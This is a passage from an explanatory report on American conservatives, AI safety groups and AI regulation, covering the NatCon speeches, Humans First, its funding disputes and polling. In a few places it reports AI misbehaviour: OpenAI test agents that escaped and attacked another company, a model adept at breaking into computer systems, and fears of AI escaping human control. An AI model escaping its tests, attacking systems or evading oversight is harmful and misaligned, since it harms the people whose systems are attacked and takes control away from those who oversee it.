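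He also cited a prediction by the chief executive Dario Amodei that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Stokes points out that such forecasts help AI companies raise money, because investors take them to mean that the market for AI is the whole market for human labor. Populists who quote them are trusting executives they otherwise refuse to believe. But Stokes, who doubts that AI will soon replace most workers, reports that his company no longer hires programmers below the most senior grades because AI tools do the junior work.

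Michael Toscano directs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies. He told the conference that the government, in pushing for speed to beat China and grow the economy, was asking Americans to give up a happier future for their children and grandchildren. He also urged conservatives to learn from labor unions, which have long experience with new machines. This was an unusual suggestion for a Republican audience, but it is consistent with putting the family's livelihood ahead of economic growth.

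Hawley said that protecting children should be the "lodestar" of AI regulation. He cited internal Meta documents that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. He also cited the death of a teenager, saying ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had made that allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI the previous month. Hawley wanted technical standards to stop harmful conversations with minors, and perhaps age checks for chatbots. His program combines content rules with the inspection of dangerous models.

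### National sovereignty

In his closing remarks at the conference, Bannon said he didn't want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people because he wasn't sure how dedicated they were to the United States. The Gazette's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference* reported that his advice to the president covered China, Iran, Big Tech and tariffs. He evidently saw technology companies as a threat to national independence, much like a foreign rival.

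This reasoning also gives populists an answer to Cruz's argument that regulation would help China. On an April 2026 broadcast of War Room, Bannon and his guests discussed American chip exports and the training of foreign students at American universities as sources of China's progress in AI, according to the transcript and summary in StationLM's *Episode 5289* (2026). Bannon had called at NatCon for a "hard" separation from China. On this view, the United States could keep its lead by cutting China off from chips and expertise, without leaving American companies unregulated. The plan depends on export limits holding China back more than safety rules would slow American developers.

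Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed the moratorium in defense of state sovereignty. She told Salon that it was "a poison pill" and that Trump had not campaigned on it, unlike the border and energy policies in the same bill. In the June post announcing her opposition, she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. That is a good reason to let the states keep their powers, but it would not commit her to supporting a federal testing law.

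### Who speaks of catastrophe

| Speaker | Main reasons for restraining AI | Statements about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Company power; blasphemy; sovereignty | Calls AI irreversible and the most dangerous technology in history; signed the May 2026 letter asking for government approval of powerful models |
| Joe Allen | Human dignity | *Dark Aeon* includes the danger that AI escapes human control |
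| Geoffrey Miller | Survival, then education, work, marriage and religion | Puts the chance that superintelligence causes extinction well above 50% |
| Josh Hawley | Company power; work; children | No extinction argument in his conference speech, though he wanted government inspection of frontier systems |
| Rachel Bovard | Human dignity | Worries about spiritual corruption more than extinction |
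| Michael Toscano | Family; work | Not his theme at the conference |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights | Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do |
| Matt Walsh | Dystopia | Calls AI probably the greatest crisis "we face as a species" |

In a November 2025 post quoted by Raw Story, Walsh, a podcaster at the conservative Daily Wire, said the country was "sleepwalking into our dystopian future". Since a dystopia is a bad life for people who are still alive, his words could describe a crisis of unemployment and fake images affecting all of humanity just as well as extinction.

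The evidence on Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded Blaze Media, is thinner. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reports that he attended a meeting convened by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, which led to a joint platform against building superintelligence for now. His attendance suggests he takes the danger seriously but doesn't show which of these arguments persuades him.

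Allen's interest in loss of control is clearer. Shortform's *Dark Aeon Summary* says he discusses systems that pursue goals at odds with human interests and become impossible to manage. He has also interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone.

Bannon moved toward this view in public as AI became more capable. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways into computer systems that the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called in the big banks to discuss it. Bannon told his audience that the exploitation of children was terrible, but that the "beating heart of the issue" was what the companies were creating and who had any control over it (StationLM). He seems to mean both whether anyone can stop the AI and who gives it orders. A safety researcher would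 regard these as separate problems, and a law could solve one without solving the other.

Hawley's proposal for inspection comes from the second concern. Citing distrust of AI developers, he wanted the government to examine frontier systems so that the public could understand what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He turned the idea into a bill later that month. Such inspections could also find dangerous capabilities.

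### Geoffrey Miller's talk on extinction

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made the most deliberate attempt to put extinction risk in conservative terms. He has followed AI since the 1990s, when he worked on neural networks and robots, and he thought that safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were ignoring possible allies on the right. He posted the full text of his NatCon talk as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), under the username geoffreymiller.

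He began with the technical problem. Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line like ordinary software. The resulting network has over a trillion numerical connections, and nobody can inspect those numbers, which would take a person about 130,000 years to read aloud, to see what the system will do. He added that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all warned of human extinction from AI.

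Miller then said that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he talks about extinction. So he spent most of the talk on what would happen if superintelligence spared humanity and worked as its makers hoped:

- AI tutors would teach children the values of the companies that trained them, which he expected to be secular and left-wing.
- AI systems would take every job and multiply faster than any immigrant population. They would never assimilate, and families would live on welfare paid for by taxes on AI companies.
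- Young people would prefer artificial partners to husbands and wives.
- Superintelligence would become a "sand-god", so called because computer chips contain silicon from sand, and would replace the God of the Bible.

The comparison with immigration is the cleverest part, since it redirects a fear the audience already had toward data centers. The weakest part is his handling of expert opinion. He said that most AI safety experts put the chance of doom at 20% or more, but people tend to enter that field because they are already worried. A 2023 survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts found a median of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. He could have used that figure, which is still alarming.

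Miller wanted a treaty to shut down superintelligence development everywhere, and he wanted those who pursue it treated as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith". He argued that China would agree because the two countries were racing toward the same cliff, and neither would gain by getting there first. This holds if both governments believe that nobody can control superintelligence. A government that thought it could would have a strong reason to cheat, so the treaty would depend on persuading Beijing and Washington of a point that Miller found hard to get across to his friends.

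Miller reported good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media. After another session, a panel on heroism, he told Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism, according to *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, the think tank where Toscano works, republished the article.

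Some of the sharpest criticism of Miller came from people who share his fear. Kaj Sotala, replying on the forum LessWrong, objected that Miller had listed "Rationalists", a community that includes many AI safety researchers, among the groups with a rival religion, and that anyone persuaded by the talk would discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller answered that moral stigma was the main weapon available and that technical safety work was often "safety-washing", a way for companies to look responsible. He may be right about some companies, but a testing law needs examiners who understand frontier models, and a conservative who had learned from Miller to despise such people would have little reason to trust their results.

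### How the censorship grievance can lead to regulation

Cruz and Andreessen argue that government should have less power over AI because officials and activists used technology companies to silence conservatives. Hawley shares this grievance but wants more regulation. He and Cruz differ mostly over whom they blame, with Cruz emphasizing the officials who pressured the platforms and Hawley the companies that controlled the platforms.

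The history supports both views. Zuckerberg's letter to Jordan described both White House pressure and Meta's own responsibility. Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, while he was still president, so they were not acting on the president's orders. Conservatives who remember this have reason to think that freeing companies from regulation would leave their power over speech intact.

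The AI version of the argument is about the people whose ratings shape a chatbot's answers. In its paper on training with such ratings, which Stokes quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the model learned the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its hired raters and researchers. Stokes compares this to choosing the books of a sacred canon, and thinks conservatives should care who chooses.

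Bovard does not want to leave the choice to right-wing investors either. She told Blaze Media that she didn't like having the billionaire investor Peter Thiel at the head of her coalition. He didn't share her values, she said, and she had spent decades in a movement run by libertarians who didn't share them. Her distrust is a serious problem for Sacks and Andreessen, who offer conservatives protection from left-wing censors but ask them to trust Silicon Valley in return.

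Conservatives' grievance against the platforms does not settle what the regulation should be. Hawley proposed repealing Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Repeal would punish the platforms, but it might also lead them to delete more, since the safest response to a threatened lawsuit is to remove the post. It would also have little effect on catastrophic risk. The grievance helps with that problem indirectly, by making conservatives willing to let outsiders inspect the companies.

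### Hostility to the companies

Critics can fairly ask whether these conservatives, Bannon above all, fear AI or simply dislike the people who make it. His quarrel with Musk was partly about H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, and in January 2025 he called Musk "evil" over them, according to OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). He later urged Trump to nationalize Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In November 2025 he said of the AI industry's leaders, "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything" (Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025)). He has also noticed that the cause is popular, telling Axios that the technology billionaires "unite the populist left and right" (quoted in AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*).

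Stokes adds that Bannon will tell any reporter that data centers are draining the country's aquifers, when by reasonable estimates all American data centers account for about 0.2% of freshwater consumption. He believes that populists of the right and left raise concerns about water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken the billionaires, but he concludes that Bannon's real aims are spiritual.

For others it explains much less. The publisher's description of *Dark Aeon* on Hoopla quotes Allen's phrase "good people constructing a digital abomination", which suggests that he doesn't merely hate the people building AI. Miller advises a company that uses AI to match people for marriage. Their objections would apply just as much to a superintelligence built by the Pentagon or by a company full of Christian conservatives. Hawley's argument about power might not apply if the public controlled the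 system and people kept their jobs.

Hostility to AI companies also doesn't reliably produce concern about catastrophe. Roger McNamee, an investor and harsh critic of the technology industry, told Woolf that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem revolutionary, and that a statistical process applied to old data cannot threaten humanity. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. A populist who distrusts everything AI executives say could likewise decide that the risk is a sales pitch. The attack by OpenAI's escaped test agents weakens McNamee's argument, but the suspicion behind it won't disappear.

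### State control of what models say

The other worry is that these conservatives would accept government control of a model's politics as long as their own side was in charge. Some of their language gives reason for this worry. When Miller asked what AI tutors would teach, he contrasted Christian faith and family values with the "leftist, secular, globalist" values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and did not suggest that tutors should be neutral. Stokes's comparison with a canon implies that every model teaches somebody's creed. If so, a conservative who gains power has little reason to let Anthropic choose it.

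Their formal proposals are more restrained. Hawley's conference program would regulate what chatbots say to children, but it contains no rule about political opinions. According to Axios, the May 2026 letter that Bannon signed asks that systems require approval if they could help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

But Sacks's warning about officials who control releases applies to the letter too, and Bannon's side needs to answer it. Hawley's phrase about learning what companies "plan to build and deploy" is broad enough for examiners to ask about almost anything, including political training. The letter's list of dangers would be a better limit if Congress wrote it into the law and barred examiners from considering a model's opinions.

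## The alliance between AI safety groups and conservatives, and its critics

Bannon and Hawley took up AI regulation because of their quarrel with the technology companies, whereas most people who worked on catastrophic risk from AI had started from concern about the technology itself. Very few of these people were conservatives, so after Trump won the November 2024 election they needed to find Republicans who would listen to them.

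### Why safety advocates looked to the right

Earlier that year AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, had surveyed alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism (EA) movement. EA is a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Fewer than 2% of respondents identified as conservative. Some conservatives may have preferred not to identify themselves, but hardly enough to change the overall result.

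AE Studio published the figure in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a November 2024 post on LessWrong. The company reasoned that Trump might well be president when developers built AI as capable as people, so safety advocates had to learn to talk to his party. It had already tried out several arguments on Republican members of Congress, their staff and think tanks. It told them that preventing human extinction is conservative in the plainest sense. It invoked Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who insisted on planning for a nuclear war that others refused to think about. It also argued that an uncontrollable AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, so the United States had to lead in safety as well as in power.

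AE Studio proposed a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with very little regulation of companies. It expected a Republican government to refuse to accept a large "alignment tax", researchers' term for the performance a developer gives up to make a model safe. It therefore put its hopes in techniques that would make models both safer and more useful. Training on human ratings is one such technique, since it made chatbots better behaved and easier to sell. Nobody has shown that such techniques will have both benefits for AI more capable than its makers.

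The company reported that policymakers grew alarmed when they heard how little engineers understand about what happens inside their own models, and that some then suggested remedies themselves, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute. It admitted in a footnote that it does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund. Policymakers' reactions in a meeting are weak evidence of how they will vote, and in the moratorium fight seven months later, the leading Republican opponents talked about children and states' rights.

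The coalition that formed differed from the one AE Studio had imagined. The company thought Andreessen and investors like him might fund alignment research. It also advised that Republicans hear the case from genuine conservatives, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be". Sixteen months later, Andreessen's allies were accusing safety groups of pretending to be conservative.

### Two joint statements

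The Future of Life Institute organized the alliance's two main documents. It published the first, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute later counted 71,390 signers, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

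Bannon signed the call for a ban on AI superintelligence alongside Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two evangelical leaders also signed. One of them, Johnnie Moore, wanted powerful AI tools developed quickly to cure diseases, but called smarter-than-human machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral."

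The sentence is short enough for all these people to agree on, but it provides no judge of the scientific consensus, no measure of public support and no agency to enforce the ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, the prohibition ends when the science is ready. Geoffrey Miller, who wants the world to treat superintelligence as evil, later signed a document with the same two conditions and presumably hopes nobody ever meets them. The two men would come into conflict only when a company claimed to have a safe design.

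That later document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles. Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) reports that participants wrote it in several workshops and settled the text after meeting in New Orleans. They published it on March 4. Besides the ban on superintelligence, they want off-switches on powerful systems, legal liability for developers, tests of chatbots before release, and protection for children, workers and privacy.

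The conservative signers include Bannon, Beck, Michael Toscano's Institute for Family Studies and Ryan Anderson, head of the Ethics and Public Policy Center. Those on the left include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and Ralph Nader. Few other American political documents have been signed by both Bannon and Randi Weingarten, the head of the teachers' union. But the conservatives named here are broadcasters, pastors and scholars, and none is a member of Congress.

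The institute backed the declaration with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. It also found at least one ally in office, Governor DeSantis, who in March 2026 directed Florida's state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The arrangement targeted companion chatbots and did not cover catastrophic risk.

### Humans First and the lobbying groups

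Several organizations work on the alliance full time. The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the network, signed the superintelligence statement with a warning about "power without moral restraint". The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the former Tea Party organizer Brendan Steinhauser, tries to reach conservatives through their own media. Humans First began more ambitiously, as a mass movement with left and right wings.

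The fullest account of the group's origins is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer, an AI news site, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest effective altruist grantmaker. Joe Allen was calling his position "humans first" by May 2025, while he worked on Bannon's War Room. He says he began talks that summer with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for its 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction. The center is unrelated to CAISI, the similarly named federal testing office. In January 2026 Oliver Zhang, the center's managing director, and a colleague incorporated the group in California.

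Allen, a co-founder of Humans First, thought from the start that its sponsors, including the center, were exaggerating the dangers of AI. He told Transformer that AI would not bring the collective ruin that "doomers" expect, though he found their warnings compelling enough to build a movement on.

Steinhauser recommended Amy Kremer to lead the conservative wing. She had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009, founded Women for Trump, and obtained the permit for the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, that preceded the attack on the Capitol. She took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing. The group held nine town halls in March and asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their large investors, according to Spitfire News, an independent newsletter.

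The two wings stayed together for about a month. In April Humans First became an organization of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways", and she told Transformer that she needed her people's trust and would not have it if she was tied to Trump's opponents. In Transformer's assessment, the attacks described below also played a significant part, since the president listened to several of the critics. McCoy left the new left-wing group before it was fully set up. Allen left too, because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement.

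Under Kremer, Humans First organized the May 2026 letter in which Trump's allies asked him to require approval of powerful models, then turned to data centers. She had joined because of stories about chatbots that manipulate children or help adults commit crimes or kill themselves. At a July protest in New Jersey that Transformer attended, more than 30 people marched against a planned data center. Few of them knew much about Humans First beyond its name. They were angry about the project in their town and had already been fighting it at council meetings, and the national group gave them a date and some publicity.

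### The attack from the right

Critics attacked Humans First before it split. In March, half an hour after a town hall began in a Manhattan church, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, shared on X The Dossier's essay about the group, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, and called the group "a censorship power play". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that the post had more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, reposted it and called the essay "troubling". Sacks's phrase appears in the essay, where Jordan Schachtel applies it to the effective altruists' whole policy program.

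Schachtel argued that the AI safety movement needed a messenger who did not look like one of its own, because its donors were progressives from the San Francisco area and most conservatives saw its proposals for regulating AI as censorship. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First without publicizing their jobs there, and two months later they set up a companion lobbying organization. They recruited Allen for his standing with Bannon's audience. Schachtel allowed that Bannon and Beck had probably come to their views honestly, through religion and years of commentary, but wrote that the organizers had "harvested" those views.

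He expected the harm to come after conservatives had helped pass a law on AI safety, when people from the same institutions, hardly any of them on the right, would write the standards and decide which outputs counted as harmful. He also thought regulation would make the United States lose the race with China.

Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that the group's website used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. Berrien argued in *Fake MAGA?*, a Daily Wire article, that no genuinely right-leaning group would choose Action Network or qualify to use it, and pointed to the organizers who had worked for Harris and for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump. Nathan Leamer, a spokesman for a pro-AI campaign partly funded by Andreessen's firm, made almost the opposite complaint. He compared Kremer to the French general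 who led the storming of the Bastille, which treats her populism as genuine and excessive.

Schachtel had much of the history right. Zhang and his colleague did incorporate the group. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organizers, confirmed to NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated it and lent it money. Ornstein signed the Pro-Human declaration under the center's name. Anyone who went to an early town hall expecting a spontaneous movement had reason to feel misled, even though the organizers disclosed the connection when reporters asked.

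Some of the later evidence is weaker. Berrien wrote that the group had retreated from its "America First" label to calling itself nonpartisan, but the nonpartisan phase came first. The left-wing organizers he cited from NBC's March report belonged to that phase, and the use of a progressive platform may also date from it. Logan Dobson, a Republican consultant, claimed that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated, but he was apparently wrong.

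The groups rejected the charge of manipulation. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," Allen told NBC News, and his earlier use of the group's name supports him. The Center for AI Safety wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Kremer said that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. Her answer rebuts the accusation that she deceived conservatives better than the accusation that somebody used her.

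On censorship, Schachtel gave no example of Humans First proposing a rule about adults' political opinions. The best evidence of what its sponsor wants from the law is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and similar disasters. Humans First did campaign for DeSantis's bill requiring a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot, but Republican legislatures have passed similar laws on their own. Schachtel's argument therefore rests on a prediction about future officials, the same one Sacks makes about any power to approve models, and that prediction doesn't depend on who funds Humans First.

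### The money

Grant records confirm a financial link between effective altruism and the group's parent, the Center for AI Safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The center received $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, 2022) and $4,025,729 in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, 2023). But that October, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended a final "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to cover about a year of operations.

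These three grants total about $11.1 million. Schachtel's figure was more than $12 million, and grants for particular projects could explain the difference. The exit grant should have run out by the end of 2024, more than a year before Humans First was incorporated. The Washington Examiner's statement that the group's "early funding came from Open Philanthropy" is therefore stronger than the records support. The documented money went to the center, which later made the loan.

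Kremer told the Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that "we have not taken any money from him". The first claim was nearly right, since his last gift was two and a half years earlier. The second is true of direct gifts, but Humans First had a loan from the center that it had not repaid by August. Although the group campaigns against hidden money in politics, Kremer declined to tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

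The alliance's critics are no more open about their funding. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, part of a pro-Trump network that promotes AI. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* notes that Innovation Council's legal form lets it keep its donors secret. When Transformer investigated a network of technology nonprofits, Leamer attacked the site for its effective altruist funding but did not provide a list of donors to his own groups, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

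The largest number in the dispute comes from the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group. According to its report *The $43 Billion Machine*, released in late April 2026, effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic are "deploying" $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Buzzetti, rounded the first figure up and wrote that these groups had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The Examiner then reported that the movement had spent billions to shape the debate over AI.

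The Bull Moose Project attributes $3.9 billion of the total to Coefficient Giving's grants. That figure is plausible. InfluenceWatch, the guide to nonprofits run by Thayer's organization, puts the grantmaker's total at over $4 billion as of February 2026, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* gives about $7 billion at a later date. But the grants cover everything Coefficient does, and Semafor describes it as a major force in global public health and animal welfare. The $3.9 billion therefore includes money for work unrelated to electing Democrats, such as preventing malaria in Africa.

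The share for AI is much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, citing a tally on LessWrong, puts AI safety grants at about $336 million between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of $2.8 billion. If that share held, about $470 million of the $3.9 billion went to AI safety. That is still a lot of money for a small field, and conservatives may reasonably ask what it bought.

The Bull Moose Project counts $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats. One donor is Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who argues for rapid AI development and so is an unlikely participant in a plot to slow it down. Another is Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. After his company collapsed, he said he had given Republicans about as much as Democrats without disclosing it. He is an unreliable source, but a senior colleague who gave mostly to Republicans pleaded guilty to making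 illegal contributions. In Buzzetti's press release, the 99.8% covers only Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The grants and political donations total about $4.5 billion, and the published summary has no breakdown of the rest.

Still, Moskovitz himself gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, by the project's count. A Republican senator who learns that a safety group's money once came from him has reason to be cautious about its politics. The same report complains that fellowships paid for by Coefficient have placed sympathetic staff in Senate offices and federal departments. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy has said it played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows of Horizon, the best-known such program, but a funder can still shape a program by deciding that it should exist.

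### Hostile rhetoric and the fear of a partisan cause

Safety advocates also had doubts about the alliance, including about the language that seemed to win conservatives over. After The Verge reported on Miller's conference appearance in September 2025, excerpts posted on LessWrong led to an argument between Miller and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, over Miller's hostility toward people in AI. Miller said the same excerpts drew little interest on the main effective altruist forum.

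Miller relied on stigma because he thought treaties and regulation would not be enough. He also thought many people in the safety community were naive and that "bad actors" in the industry were manipulating them. Stigma is part of the reason scientists have mostly refrained from trying to clone human beings, which no worldwide treaty forbids.

But a taboo on cloning left embryologists free to do nearly everything else, while Miller saw little value even in the researchers a testing law would need as examiners. His critics had the stronger argument for anyone who wants testing, though Miller's position is consistent for someone who wants a permanent ban and expects no test to be good enough. Kremer's version does less damage because she leaves the engineers alone and criticizes "Big Tech billionaires" who, she says, deplatformed Trump and silenced people who questioned the official account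 of COVID-19.

Miller also told the conference that lobbyists wanted to let "our political enemies" summon dangerous demons. AE Studio had warned of this kind of partisan split in 2024, when five Democrats and no Republicans signed a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures. It suspected that members of both parties would have signed such a letter six to eight months earlier. If conservatives use the issue to attack liberal California, Democrats may lose interest as Republicans once did.

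The split of Humans First increased that danger. Kremer may be right that conservatives trust a conservative group more, and she was meeting lawmakers in July. But as of August the left-wing counterpart was still unfinished and had lost its leader. A safety law will probably need votes from both parties to pass the Senate.

### Objections from the left

Spitfire News raised a more basic objection after attending the Manhattan town hall. Any federal law the two wings won together would take effect under Trump, and DeSantis would enforce it in Florida. Democrats would supply votes but have little say over how officials used the law. Conservatives who fear a Democratic AI regulator make the same argument.

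The newsletter's main example was children's safety. To keep minors off companion chatbots, companies may have to check everyone's age, which can mean collecting identity documents that hackers could steal. Nearly everyone at the town hall raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them, but the organizers were promoting a Florida bill that might well require such checks. Allen dismissed this criticism. The objection is serious for chatbot laws, but it does not apply to laws that require audits of frontier developers, because those audits collect nothing about users.

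Spitfire also repeated the suspicion that warnings about extinction help the biggest companies write their own rules, citing money the Center for AI Safety had taken from people connected with the technology industry. The center disputes this. Critics accuse the center of serving either the left or Big Tech, depending on whether they are on the right or the left. Both groups can point to Moskovitz, a Democratic donor who made his fortune at Facebook and also invested in Anthropic.

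Kremer's past troubles the left more than her funding does. Before the New Jersey protest, some progressives wrote to a local organizer, Renee Spaziani, that they feared Humans First stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani went ahead with the protest. She learned only that day that Kremer had helped organize January 6, and she said her focus was on the data center. Kremer has since hired Cathy Latham, who signed documents falsely certifying that Trump had won Georgia in 2020, as state director for Texas.

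People who regard January 6 as an attack on democracy find it hard to accept leaders such as Kremer in a campaign for democratic control of AI. The argument for accepting them is that nobody can plausibly call Kremer a secret liberal, so she can criticize the president's AI policy from inside his own movement. That advantage depends on her keeping her standing in the movement, and it would matter less if Democrats controlled Washington. The allies would keep most of the benefit if each side recruited its own people and signed the same short text, which is close to what they do now.

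### What the allies agree on

The Pro-Human declaration is the fullest record of what the two sides could both sign. Most of it can stand apart from rules about political speech:

| Subject | What signers want | Does it regulate speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No development before scientific consensus and public support | No |
| Highly autonomous systems | Independent review before development; off-switches; no self-replication | No |
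| Liability | Developers answer for defects; executives face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm and for prohibited systems aimed at children | Only where it concerns what systems do with children |
| Chatbots | Tests before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts; no manipulation or addiction | Yes, though not political opinion |
| AI-generated content | Labels wherever people could mistake it for human work | Yes, by requiring a disclosure |
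| Misinformation and political bias | Nothing | No |

The last row is the strongest evidence against Schachtel. Unions, progressive groups and effective altruists helped write a long list of demands when their influence over the coalition was greatest, but they left out the two subjects conservatives had most expected to see. Conservatives did not insist on a rule against "woke" models.

The agreement on testing is narrower than it looks. The declaration specifies tests only for chatbots' effects on mental health, and its independent review applies to highly autonomous systems that might escape control. A model that could teach someone to grow a pathogen, but does only what its users ask, would fall outside both provisions, and only a general call for "independent safety standards" might cover it. Bannon's letter two months later was more specific about weapons.

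The signers oppose exempting AI companies from regulation, but their declaration has no principle on whether federal law should override state law, the question that split Cruz from Blackburn. They also did not specify who the reviewer would be. Progressive signers might trust a new federal agency, while conservative ones might prefer a national laboratory, the courts or the states.

One principle reads "AI must not curtail individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association." This limits AI and, at least by implication, its owners. Sacks's objection is about officials, and none of the principles would stop a reviewer from holding back a model because of its opinions. Adding a principle that did so might have lost some signatures on the left, where many groups want the government to check AI for racial and other bias. But it would have given Kremer a better reply to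 the censorship charge than any statement about who had lent her money.

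## What Republican voters fear from AI

Transformer reports that many people in the AI safety movement had concluded from polls that conservatives were "primed" to join them and needed only the right leader. The activists who recruited Kremer acted on that theory. The polls do show that about half of Republicans are uneasy about AI and that a majority want more regulation, but they show much less fear of an AI catastrophe.

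Pollsters can ask how worried people are about AI in general, whether they want more regulation, whether they think AI could cause a catastrophe, or how that fear compares with their other fears. A Republican who dislikes chatbots in schools will count as "concerned" without having thought about extinction.

### General concern

In June 2025, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Among Republicans, 50% said they were more concerned, as did 51% of Democrats, with independents counted in the party they lean toward (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but the share who were more concerned had fallen nine points since 2023, while the share among Democrats had risen from 31% in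 2021.

The parties have probably moved apart since then. In a survey for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, published in October, found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Differences between the pollsters may explain part of the Republican drop. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company between the two polls, so a rise would have been less surprising than a drop. Trump had been calling warnings about AI a "hoax".

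Opinions of AI companies have split in the same direction. Republicans and Democrats thought about equally well of them in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans had warmed to them and Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, according to the Axios Harris reputation survey reported by The Washington Times (2026). *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found no link between party and concern about AI, but it came out in March 2025, around the time the two parties' levels of concern met.

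### Support for regulation

A narrow majority of Republicans say no when pollsters simply ask whether the government is doing enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found this in early 2026. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found almost the same in October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

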